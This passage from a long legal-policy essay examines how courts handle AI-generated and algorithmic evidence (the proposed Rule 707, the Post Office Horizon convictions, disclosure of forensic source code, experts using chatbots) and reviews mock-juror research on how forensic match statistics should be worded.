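Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. If the prosecutor calls only the officer who ran the search, and the officer tells the jury what came up on the screen, no expert has given an opinion and the rule may not apply.

The remaining test is authentication, which requires a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that the process produces an accurate result. However, the judge need only find that a reasonable jury could believe this, which is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". Rule 902(13) also lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness. The hearsay rule does not make up for this weak check, because it covers only statements by people.

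The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed several recent cases of this kind in the papers for its May meeting. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had been disappearing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her home and traced it to Gafford's residence. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested one by mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court held that her testimony was enough. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, objected that it could be enough only under the low standard for authentication.

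*Gafford* can also support leaving the rules alone. The trial run was a sensible test, and calling an Apple engineer would probably have added more expense than information.

*United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking prosecution, was a harder case with a better outcome. The government offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. Defence experts were ready to testify that someone had modified the spreadsheets several times and that AI had probably helped to create them. The government had a certificate describing in general terms where the spreadsheets came from, but said it had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more proof that they were accurate. Capra worried that the judge had treated a question of reliability as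 one of authentication. Another judge could have applied the authentication rules as written and admitted them.

In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and imprisonment in St. Louis, which rested largely on a mistaken face recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. The judge allowed a claim against the police department for failing to train them. If only officers like these testified about such a match, nobody could tell the jury how often the software was wrong.

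### The attempt to write Rule 707

The committee began studying AI in 2023. It drafted a separate Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702 again so soon after the last change. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The draft was published in August.

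The two-sentence draft required "machine-generated evidence" to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The draft would cover, for example, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to prove that a doctor had missed something.

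The committee counted 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was far too broad because it could seem to include emails and surveillance footage. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also attacked the exemption for simple instruments. AAJ (2026) pointed out that one of the committee's examples, a mercury thermometer, is not a machine that generates anything, and that a Google Maps result is very different. Capra replied that the rule would reach only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, which excludes emails and routine data. That is a fair reading of the draft, but AAJ doubted that judges would apply it consistently.

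Other critics feared that the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) and some plaintiffs' law firms argued that describing how to admit AI evidence without an expert would encourage lawyers to try it. Capra called this a misconception, because lawyers can already do so with less proof than the rule would require. He was right about the existing law, but a new rule might well encourage some lawyers anyway.

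By May 2026 Capra had prepared three new versions. The first required an expert to prove reliability to the judge. The second made this the normal requirement but allowed exceptions. The third required an expert at the trial as well. Committee members preferred the second, which differed from the published draft in several ways:

| | Draft of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" output equivalent to expert testimony | Output of "artificial intelligence" equivalent to expert testimony |
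| Expert | No requirement | Ordinarily necessary to prove reliability to the judge; other proof only in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | In the explanatory note only | A condition of admission |
| Exemption in the text | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof, known as judicial notice |

The redraft used a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives people define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this might include a spreadsheet that forecasts a shop's lost profits. The Department of Justice pointed out that it uses a different definition and that many familiar forensic tools mix AI with other technology.

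The second version also leaves the jury in a weaker position than the judge. As Andrea Roth, a law professor advising the committee, read the draft, the judge would normally hear from an expert, though perhaps only through a written statement. The jury might then receive the output with nobody to cross-examine. In its letter *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the business group Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial. Since jurors decide the evidence's weight, the third version seems better suited to their job. But Rule 707 would then add little, because Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert testifies.

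The committee held a symposium in Boston on October 15, 2026 instead of publishing the redraft. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On November 3, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. The process is slow in any case. In May, Furman told the committee that its companion proposal on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028 even if it went out for comment that summer.

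### The case for a rule, for waiting, and for using hearsay

Supporters of a rule say the problem already exists. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing AI-generated evidence without experts. She distinguished two uses of the phone-extraction tool Cellebrite. A straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if an AI tool then analyzes those contents for patterns or relationships, it is doing an expert's job, and a court should test its output as it would expert testimony. Roth added that a judge can currently admit the AI tool's conclusions through a lay witness, without any scrutiny under Rule 702. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 for much the same reason.

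The Department of Justice said it would rather have no rule. It thought that AI evidence without an expert had not yet become a problem, and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait, because a rule might be out of date almost as soon as it took effect.

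The shortage of reported cases is a weaker reason to wait than it looks, because when a lay witness reads out a result that the defence has no means of challenging, there is no ruling to report. Uncertainty over definitions is a better reason, since the rule could take more time than it saves if lawyers have to argue about whether every piece of software counts as AI.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI (article abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out.

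This would reverse the starting point, making an AI statement inadmissible unless it fitted an exception. Some existing exceptions suit machines reasonably well. Rule 807, for instance, admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, provided the other side gets notice. A well-validated program might qualify, but a chatbot's guess about who committed a robbery would not.

Furman's committee had been sceptical of using hearsay rules as a solution, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But excluding the statement by default would still be useful, since it would push the party who wants to use it to find an expert who can answer questions. One difficulty with Bellin's proposal, as with Rule 707, is that a judge would have to decide what counts as AI.

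Ontario has tried to regulate disclosure more directly. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed civil rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, the prompts used and how the system was trained. In November 2026 the proposal was with the province's attorney general. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had questioned whether the rules were needed, arguing that existing law could cover AI evidence.

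### The English presumption and the Post Office prosecutions

England once had a stricter rule than anything the American committee proposed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement was burdensome and did little good, and Parliament abolished it in 1999.

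Courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence that it wasn't. If the defence could point to such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the machine was reliable. The presumption works well enough for clocks and traffic lights, because people usually notice when one is broken. But a large software system can work for most users and fail for a few, and its owner may be the only one with records of the failures.

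The Post Office's Horizon system had this problem. Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for post office branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often brought a private prosecution for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of those cases.

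A sub-postmaster only had to produce some evidence that Horizon was faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records, while the person in the branch saw an unexplained shortfall on the screen. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was one of the few who argued at trial that Horizon was at fault. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about the system and argued that the trial would be unfair without it. The court let the case go ahead, and in 2010 a jury convicted Misra of theft and the judge sent her to prison.

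In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

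Prosecutors had a duty to disclose evidence of bugs whoever carried the burden of proof, and the Post Office did not do so. The presumption made that failure much more damaging, because the defence had to find faults before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked. Without the presumption, the prosecution would have needed a witness who had checked the system, and that witness would have had to answer questions about known faults.

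In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption, the consultation in which Lawal, Paul and colleagues asked for access to error reports and maintenance records. The ministry proposed to leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, so it faced much the same problem of definition as the American committee.

### What the defence needs to see

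Courts in two American cases about TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program, disagreed on whether defendants need its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence wanted the code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to admit. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, regarded the code as a trade secret. It argued that validation studies were a better test, and that reading some 170,000 lines would take a reviewer more than eight years. The appeal court sided with the defence. It noted that independent reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs, and that a protective order, which limits who may see material and how they may use it, could deal with the commercial risk.

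New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence without disclosure of the code in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). It found that validation studies and other evidence showed general acceptance among scientists. Wakefield also argued that the program was in effect a witness whom he had a constitutional right to confront. The court held that the code was not a witness, and that cross-examining the program's creator satisfied his right.

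*Pickett* concerned what the defence may inspect while preparing its challenge, whereas *Wakefield* concerned what a jury may hear. *Pickett* seems the better guide for a judge who has yet to rule, because a defendant can hardly contest a program's reliability with only the studies its maker chose to rely on. The developer can testify about the design but may not know about a bug.

To find out how often a program is wrong, the defence needs the validation data and, ideally, a working copy of the program to run on samples whose true source is known. Reading the source code can reveal a mistake that shows up only with unusual samples, but it won't show the error rate. Under the notes to the May 2026 redraft of Rule 707, judges would consider whether outsiders can get research licences to test a system, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer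 who commented on the earlier draft, would also have parties identify which version of a model produced the result. This matters because a study of last year's version may not apply after an update.

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) extended disclosure to a tool that the prosecution did not plan to mention at trial. After a robbery in New Jersey, New York police ran a camera still through face recognition software, which produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. The appeal court ordered the state to hand over details such as the software's identity and error rates, any changes the analyst had made to the still, and the other candidates the software had listed, who might include the real robber. As with the line-up in the earlier example, the defence also needed to know how much the witnesses' identifications added to the software's choice.

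A right to disclosure is of limited use without someone who can understand the material. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people in the U.S. public defence community about challenging forensic software, including face recognition, gunshot detection and DNA programs. The interviewees had trouble finding experts and learning how the tools were built and used. They also described judges and jurors who accepted the output uncritically. The sample is too small to show how common these obstacles are, and the interviews give the defence's impressions of jurors rather than the jurors' own views.

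Cybercheck shows what can happen when defence lawyers challenge an algorithm's output. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold it to American police as a way to place suspects at crime scenes using publicly available data and machine learning. The company claimed accuracy above 90%. NBC News reported in 2024 that prosecutors had used Cybercheck in murder cases and that defence lawyers were disputing whether it worked as claimed. A New York judge excluded its results because the prosecution had not shown that the method was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck analysis after the company's founder, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose how the software worked.

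Under *Daubert* or *Frye*, those judges could exclude the Cybercheck evidence simply because the party offering it had failed to show that it was right. Under the English presumption, the defence would first have had to find some sign of a malfunction.

### Experts who rely on chatbots

Calling an expert does not help much if the expert is repeating a machine's answer. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation. The expert could not remember the prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it reached its answer. The judge tried Copilot and got a different figure each time from the same prompt. When someone at the court asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough to use there, its answer recommended having experts verify them. The judge found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and rejected the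 expert's calculations.

Understanding a tool is not enough either. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used two commercial programs to rate the importance of patents. He could not explain how the first one calculated its scores. He understood the second, but he had given equal weight to all its inputs, including the number of inventors, without any reason connecting them to a patent's value. The court excluded his testimony.

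Judges have been more tolerant when experts did the analysis themselves. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer with decades of experience concluded that a splitting maul, a heavy axe, was defectively designed. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The court saw "little risk" that this had affected his method and let him testify. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, by contrast, an expert used an AI tool to help draft a declaration and failed to notice that the tool had invented citations. The court excluded the declaration.

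The distinction in *Ferlito* is reasonable, but a confirmation from ChatGPT should add nothing to an expert's credibility, because a chatbot that has just read a confident conclusion may simply agree with it. A lawyer also needs to see the conversation to check whether the engineer reached his view independently.

Lawyers have started to ask for these conversations. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes litigation over a fatal 2020 explosion at a Houston factory. 3M, one of the defendants, had retained an engineer as an expert. During his deposition, the plaintiffs obtained about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The plaintiffs' lawyers called him to the stand themselves and questioned him about it. The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault, though nobody can tell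 how much the chat history affected the verdict.

No court had ordered that disclosure. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to produce an expert's prompts, reasoning that they were part of the expert's method. As of early December 2026, the order was on hold while a district judge reviewed it. The magistrate judge's reasoning is persuasive. If an expert had sent written instructions to a research assistant who then chose which documents mattered, the other side would want to read them, and a prompt can serve the same purpose as those instructions.

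### Whether a court needs an explanation or a record of accuracy

Even the people who built some systems cannot fully explain them. Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke University, argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that criminal courts seldom need to accept such systems. The alternative is an interpretable model, which a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Garrett and Rudin dispute the common belief that such models must be less accurate. In earlier work, Rudin and colleagues found that a few rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. If that holds for other tools, a government that chooses an opaque one gives up scrutiny without gaining accuracy, and Garrett and Rudin would require it to justify the choice.

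The opposing view is that a good enough track record can justify relying on an opaque system. Durán and colleagues apply a version of this view, computational reliabilism, to forensic comparisons of faces and voices. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if the process that produced it usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow each step. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests, checks that small changes do not upset the results, and a history of successful use by competent experts.

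People trust many things because they have worked before, even without an explanation of how they work. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in an article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, borrow an example from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A traveller can choose an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation. Most people would choose the second.

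The aircraft's next flight will probably be much like its last hundred, but a court cannot always assume the same of software. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, who want courts to require transparent methods, describe an image system that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would have produced excellent results, while someone who could see what the system was using would have spotted the problem at once.

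An interpretable model still needs validation, because a judge can read all nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment without knowing whether they predict anything. Some tasks, such as comparing faces, may be hard to do well with a model simple enough to follow. The real disagreement is therefore about opaque systems that have been thoroughly tested and have no interpretable alternative of similar accuracy.

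The notes to the May 2026 redraft of Rule 707 take a position between the two. Under the notes, a judge should usually exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain, but an expert may overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and producing studies that show a low error rate. That seems sensible, provided the studies use material like the evidence in the case and come from someone other than the seller. Perhaps few systems meet that standard now. Feigenson and Carney (2025) found no published tests of generative models that would satisfy *Daubert*.

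Even an excellent validation study cannot reveal a mistake in one person's data. If a clerk enters someone else's convictions in a defendant's record, a well-tested program will calculate the wrong score without any sign of an error. With a points system, the defendant's lawyer can add up the points, see that the total is too high and ask where the extra convictions came from.

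## Choosing words and numbers for forensic matches

Once a judge has admitted a match, a witness has to describe it to the jury. The witness can usually do this accurately in more than one way, and jurors may react differently to each. Psychologists have compared the options in experiments with mock jurors, who read or watch a summary of a trial and then give a verdict.

### One match in five forms

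Suppose a burglar left DNA on a window latch, and the laboratory recovered a clean profile from it. The defendant has this profile, and so does one in every 2,000 unrelated people. The burglary took place in a town with 100,000 adults. A witness could report the finding in any of these forms:

| Form | What the witness says |
|---|---|
| Categorical statement | "The DNA on the latch came from the defendant." |
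| Verbal scale | "The results give strong support to the view that the DNA came from the defendant and not from an unrelated person." |
| Random match probability | "The defendant's DNA matches. The chance that an unrelated person would also match is one in 2,000." |
| Likelihood ratio | "A match is 2,000 times more likely if the DNA came from the defendant than if it came from an unrelated person." |
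| Count | "About 50 of the adults in this town would match." |

The categorical statement is the strongest claim. About 50 people in the town would match, so it depends on evidence from outside the laboratory, as the paternity percentage did in Joseph Spann's case. According to a presentation on the US Department of Justice website, an expert can base a likelihood ratio or a statement about strength of support on the physical evidence alone.

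Verbal scales replace ranges of numbers with phrases. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes one scale on which "strong support" means a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, and "very strong support" means one between 10,000 and a million. A juror who hears "very strong support" can't tell whether the ratio is 20,000 or 900,000. The boundaries are also arbitrary and differ between scales.

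The match probability and the count work only when two samples either match or don't. Voice recordings and face images vary in how similar they are, so for these, and for mixed DNA samples, the witness usually has to choose between a likelihood ratio and a phrase that expresses one in words. Most specialists in forensic statistics favour the likelihood ratio as the logically correct measure, but jurors may struggle to use it.

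### How much weight jurors give to the number

Thompson and Newman compared three of these forms in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015). They gave 541 American adults, recruited online, a case about a sexual assault in a woman's home. She had not seen her attacker's face well, the defendant did not fit her first description, and he had a credible alibi. Depending on the version, either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on the floor linked him to the scene. The expert expressed the strength of this evidence as a random match probability (1 in 100 or 1 in a million), the equivalent likelihood ratio, or a phrase ("moderate" or "very strong" support).

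Participants first gave a verdict assuming the forensic test was inconclusive, and 3.6% convicted. After they heard about the match, 24.1% convicted on the DNA evidence and 9.9% on the shoeprint, although the expert had used the same numbers for both.

Evidence with a strength of one million should produce more convictions than evidence with a strength of 100. When the DNA and shoeprint results were combined, this clearly happened only when the expert used a random match probability. In that format, the odds of a conviction were about four times as high for the stronger evidence. Participants' estimates of the odds of guilt varied with the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but with the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when they heard a match probability.

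This apparent advantage of match probabilities depends on how the researchers asked the question. Some participants typed their odds, while others chose from a list of 17 options running from "impossible" to "certain". Among those who used the list, the strength of the evidence affected estimates in every format. They also gave the evidence more weight, changing their estimates as if its likelihood ratio were between 10 and 100. Among those who typed odds, the median implied ratio was 1.5.

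Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people respond to likelihood ratios and could not identify a best format for presenting them. They measured the weight people gave the evidence by dividing each person's odds after hearing it by their odds before. When the expert reported a ratio of one million, the median result was often below 10. The review suggests that people may only distinguish "small" ratios from "large" ones, with the boundary between 100 and 450. If so, a ratio of 500 may influence them about as much as one of 500,000.

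Giving a ratio of one million much less weight is not necessarily a mistake, because the risk of laboratory error limits how strong any match can be. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was, and used those beliefs to calculate how much the match should have changed each person's view. When participants answered from a list of options, they gave DNA about the right weight given their own beliefs, but gave shoeprints too little.

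Participants did make one clear mistake. They thought a laboratory error was less likely when the reported evidence was stronger, although the expert had said during cross-examination that the figures covered only coincidental matches. The rarity of a profile doesn't affect the chance that someone switched two tubes.

### Misreading the number

Thompson and Newman also asked participants whether several interpretations of the expert's evidence were correct. Two interpretations repeated the prosecutor's fallacy, and almost 64% of participants accepted at least one of the two. The rate was 86% among those who had heard a likelihood ratio, 78% among those who had heard a match probability and 26% among those who had heard a phrase. About 49% of participants accepted the defence attorney's fallacy, that the match had little value because many other people or shoes could also match. On average,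 participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

The fallacies went with very different verdicts:

| Fallacy accepted | Share of participants | Share of that group who convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's only | 35% | 32% |
| Defence attorney's only | 18% | 3% |
| Both | 28% | 5% |
| Neither | 12% | 15% |

Misunderstanding may have caused some of these verdicts, but people who had decided to convict may also have preferred the interpretation that made the evidence sound stronger. Also, 28% accepted both fallacies, which is odd because the two point in opposite directions. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants simply agreed with statements that resembled the expert's words. In two experiments that looked for the prosecutor's fallacy in people's own probability estimates, only 2% to 17% seemed to commit it.

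Some people misread the numbers themselves. In a 2018 experiment by Thompson and others that the review covers, 18% of those who compared match probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million thought the first was stronger evidence. Criminal-justice professionals also make mistakes. In a study by Taroni and Aitken, they accepted statements containing the prosecutor's fallacy as correct 15% of the time.

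In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) found no convincing evidence that people understand likelihood ratios better when an expert explains what they mean. They tested this with videos of an expert testifying. According to the review, 3% of those who heard the explanation changed their odds by the right amount, compared with 0.7% of those who did not. The share who seemed to commit the prosecutor's fallacy was 13% with the explanation and 17% without it.

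### When weak support backfires

Words can also make people count weak evidence against the side it supports. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave students and online recruits shoeprint evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. The phrase for 4.5 was "weak or limited" support for the prosecution. Such evidence should make guilt somewhat more likely, but participants typically treated it as a reason to think the defendant was innocent.

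This is called the weak evidence effect. According to slides from the NSW Public Defenders, who represent defendants in New South Wales, participants responded to the phrase as if the ratio were 0.75, which lowers the odds of guilt by a quarter. They responded to the phrases for ratios of 450 and 495,000 as if the ratios were only 1.18 and 1.33.

A follow-up with 404 people tested ways to prevent the effect in a burglary case. Morrison and colleagues report how many people treated weak prosecution evidence as pointing towards innocence:

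| How the expert presented it | Share who read it the wrong way round |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole scale and its numbers | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio as a number | 13% |

One explanation is that jurors may think that if "weak" support is the best the prosecution's expert can offer, something must be wrong with the case. "Weak" support for the defence did not backfire in the same way in the 2013 research, so on this evidence the effect mainly hurts prosecutors.

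Phrases produced less agreement with the prosecutor's fallacy in Thompson and Newman's experiment, but they seem to encourage another misunderstanding and are a poor choice for weak evidence. If a laboratory insists on phrases, its witnesses should at least show jurors the full scale.

### Softer wording and disclosed error rates

American judges have tried to restrain firearms examiners by limiting the words they can use. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, describe rulings that allowed examiners to say only that a gun was "more likely than not" the source of a bullet, that they held their opinion to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", or that they could not exclude the gun.

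*Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) tested wordings that judges, government bodies and examiners had used, with 200 mock jurors for each version. Jurors convicted more often when the examiner declared a match. The wording of the match did not change their verdicts or their estimates of how likely it was that the gun had fired the bullet, except that "cannot exclude the defendant's gun" led to fewer convictions and lower estimates. Cross-examination did not affect these results.

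Perhaps jurors heard that the examiner had linked the bullet to the gun and paid little attention to the qualification. They do notice the phrase "cannot exclude", but it may lead them to undervalue a good comparison. This experiment can't show which group of jurors was closer to the truth, because scientists dispute how accurate firearms examiners are. A defence expert may help more than a change of wording. Pompedda and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gutierrez and others in which mock jurors convicted less often after a defence expert challenged the examiner's conclusions and explained the limits of the science.

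Another option is to tell jurors how often the method is wrong. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 people a robbery case in which a fingerprint or a voice comparison was the only link to the defendant. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint than with the voice comparison. Hearing the error rate reduced guilty votes mainly when the evidence was a fingerprint. This makes sense if people already doubt voice comparison but assume that fingerprints are reliable. Error rates are therefore likely to be most useful for technologies that jurors already trust.

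### Bullet-matching software and pictures

Most of these experiments used human experts, and jurors might respond differently to software. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested a program that scans the scratches on two bullets and produces a match score between 0 and 1. The study analysed responses from 569 people who read about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a bullet from the scene and a gun from a car.

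The researchers varied whether the examiner reported a match, a non-match or an inconclusive result. Some participants also read about the program's score and heard from someone who had helped to develop it. The score was 0.989 for the match, 0.034 for the non-match and 0.34 for the inconclusive result. Some participants saw pictures, including photographs of a gun barrel and a bullet. If they had heard about the program, they also saw charts of its results.

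The conviction rate was 62% after the examiner reported a match, 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after a non-match. The program and the pictures had no detectable effect. Participants did not seem to mistake the match score for the probability that the defendant was guilty.

These results do not rule out that software influences jurors, because ratings were already so high that the program could hardly have raised them. About 89% of participants put the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories for reliability, and 94% did the same for the examiner's credibility. Rogers and Vanderplas recommend adding stronger cross-examination and more information about errors, so that participants have some reason for doubt.

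The program's results also always agreed with the examiner's, so no participant had to choose between them. To test whether jurors defer to software, researchers would need cases where the results conflict, such as one where the examiner reports an inconclusive result and the program gives a score of 0.98.

Software that reports likelihood ratios has had mixed results. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2018 experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich using the wording of FRStat, a program that assesses fingerprint comparisons. Mock jurors gave similar estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left the print, whether the ratio was 10 or 100,000. This result does not fit Morrison and colleagues' suggestion that people at least distinguish small ratios from large ones.

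For a face comparison, a witness might do better to describe the tests behind the ratio, so that jurors know where the number comes from. The witness could say, "When we tested the software on images of similar quality, a score this high was 50 times as common for images of the same person as for images of different people."

Evidence on the effect of pictures is also mixed. Rogers and Vanderplas cite an experiment by Cardwell and others in which seeing an animal's photograph made people more likely to believe they had "fed" it earlier in the study, whether or not they had. But in studies by Schweitzer and others, brain scans that added no information did not sway mock jurors. A sensible policy is to show jurors a picture when they need it to assess the finding. A picture of two similar bullets from the same gun is of limited use unless jurors also see how alike bullets from different guns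 can look.

### Whether a clear explanation informs or persuades

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 1,853 mock jurors. In a murder case, an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door handle was the defendant's. Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanation on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 88% higher odds of a guilty vote in the first experiment, 53% in the second and 44% in the third. The expert's gender, degree and direct contact with the evidence had no consistent effect on verdicts.

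Jurors may have liked the explanation more because they already believed the expert, so the third experiment varied the explanation itself. Some participants read testimony with the same essential content but delivered less clearly and confidently, with the word "like" scattered through it. Satisfaction was 5.67 for this version and 6.06 for the clearer one. The clearer version also made the witness seem more expert, and people who thought the witness more expert were more likely to convict. But the two versions did not produce significantly different verdicts overall.

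The researchers measured satisfaction rather than comprehension, so their findings do not show that the clearer version helped anyone understand DNA evidence. Thompson and Newman's participants were very confident in their understanding even though most of them accepted a fallacy.

A better experiment would vary the strength of the evidence as well as the explanation. If a clear explanation improves understanding, jurors who hear it should rely more on strong evidence and less on weak evidence. If they rely more on both, the explanation is only making the expert more persuasive.

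### What mock trials can show

Mock trials are good for comparing wordings. If researchers randomly split a large number of mock jurors between two wordings of the same case, a clear difference in verdicts probably comes from the wording. The conviction rates themselves are much less informative. A court can't use Thompson and Newman's 24% conviction rate to estimate how often real juries would convict on similar DNA evidence.

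Participants in these online experiments decided alone. In a real jury, someone might notice the prosecutor's fallacy and correct it, or a confident juror might persuade the others to accept it. Thompson and Newman's participants earned 70 cents, most finished within half an hour, and nobody would go to prison because of their answers. Several of the experiments included cross-examination, but a few written questions can't replace a skilled lawyer questioning a witness in person.

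Researchers also remove people who do not pay attention. Thompson and Newman made participants answer factual questions correctly before they could continue, and in their second experiment, Gittings and colleagues excluded 19% of the people they tested. Courts cannot do this, so real juries may include people who understand less than the participants did. But real jurors have much better reasons to concentrate.

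Many experiments also ask about guilt when the expert has testified only about the source of a trace. In Rogers and Vanderplas's experiment, people who heard that the bullets matched but voted not guilty gave, on average, a 76% chance that the gun was used in the crime and a 60% chance that the defendant committed it. They may have understood the match well and decided that it was not enough to convict. A researcher who asked them only about guilt might think they had undervalued the evidence.

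Replacing people with language models does not solve these problems. Pompedda and colleagues repeated the firearms experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its verdict was guilty only 9.4% of the time, and its estimates of guilt were lower after cross-examination, unlike those of the human participants.

### A model statement

The experiments show which misunderstandings a witness should try to prevent, though they have not identified a best format. For the DNA on the window latch, the witness could say the six things below. The laboratory's error rate is invented for the example, and the wording as a whole still needs testing.

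1. **"The DNA on the window latch has the same profile as the defendant's DNA."** This reports what the laboratory found without claiming that the defendant was the source.

2. **"About one in every 2,000 unrelated people has this profile, so I would expect about 50 of the 100,000 adults in this town to have it."** Match probabilities did at least as well as the other formats in helping Thompson and Newman's participants to distinguish strong evidence from weak. The witness should also do the arithmetic. In an experiment by Koehler that Rogers and Vanderplas describe, people had to identify how many matches to expect in a population of 500,000. Only 61% got it right when they had heard a frequency, such as "one in 2,000 people", and 42% when they had heard a probability.

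3. **"This is still useful evidence, because 1,999 out of every 2,000 unrelated people do not have the profile."** Hearing that 50 people would match could encourage the defence attorney's fallacy.

4. **"I cannot tell you how likely it is that the defendant left this DNA, because that also depends on the other evidence, such as where he was that night."** This addresses the prosecutor's fallacy and leaves the alibi to the jury.

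5. **"These figures do not include the risk of a mistake, such as mixing up two samples. In blind tests, our laboratory wrongly reported a match in about one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people."** Jurors may otherwise assume that the match probability covers laboratory errors. Here an error is about twice as likely as a coincidence. A witness whose laboratory has no such figure should say so.

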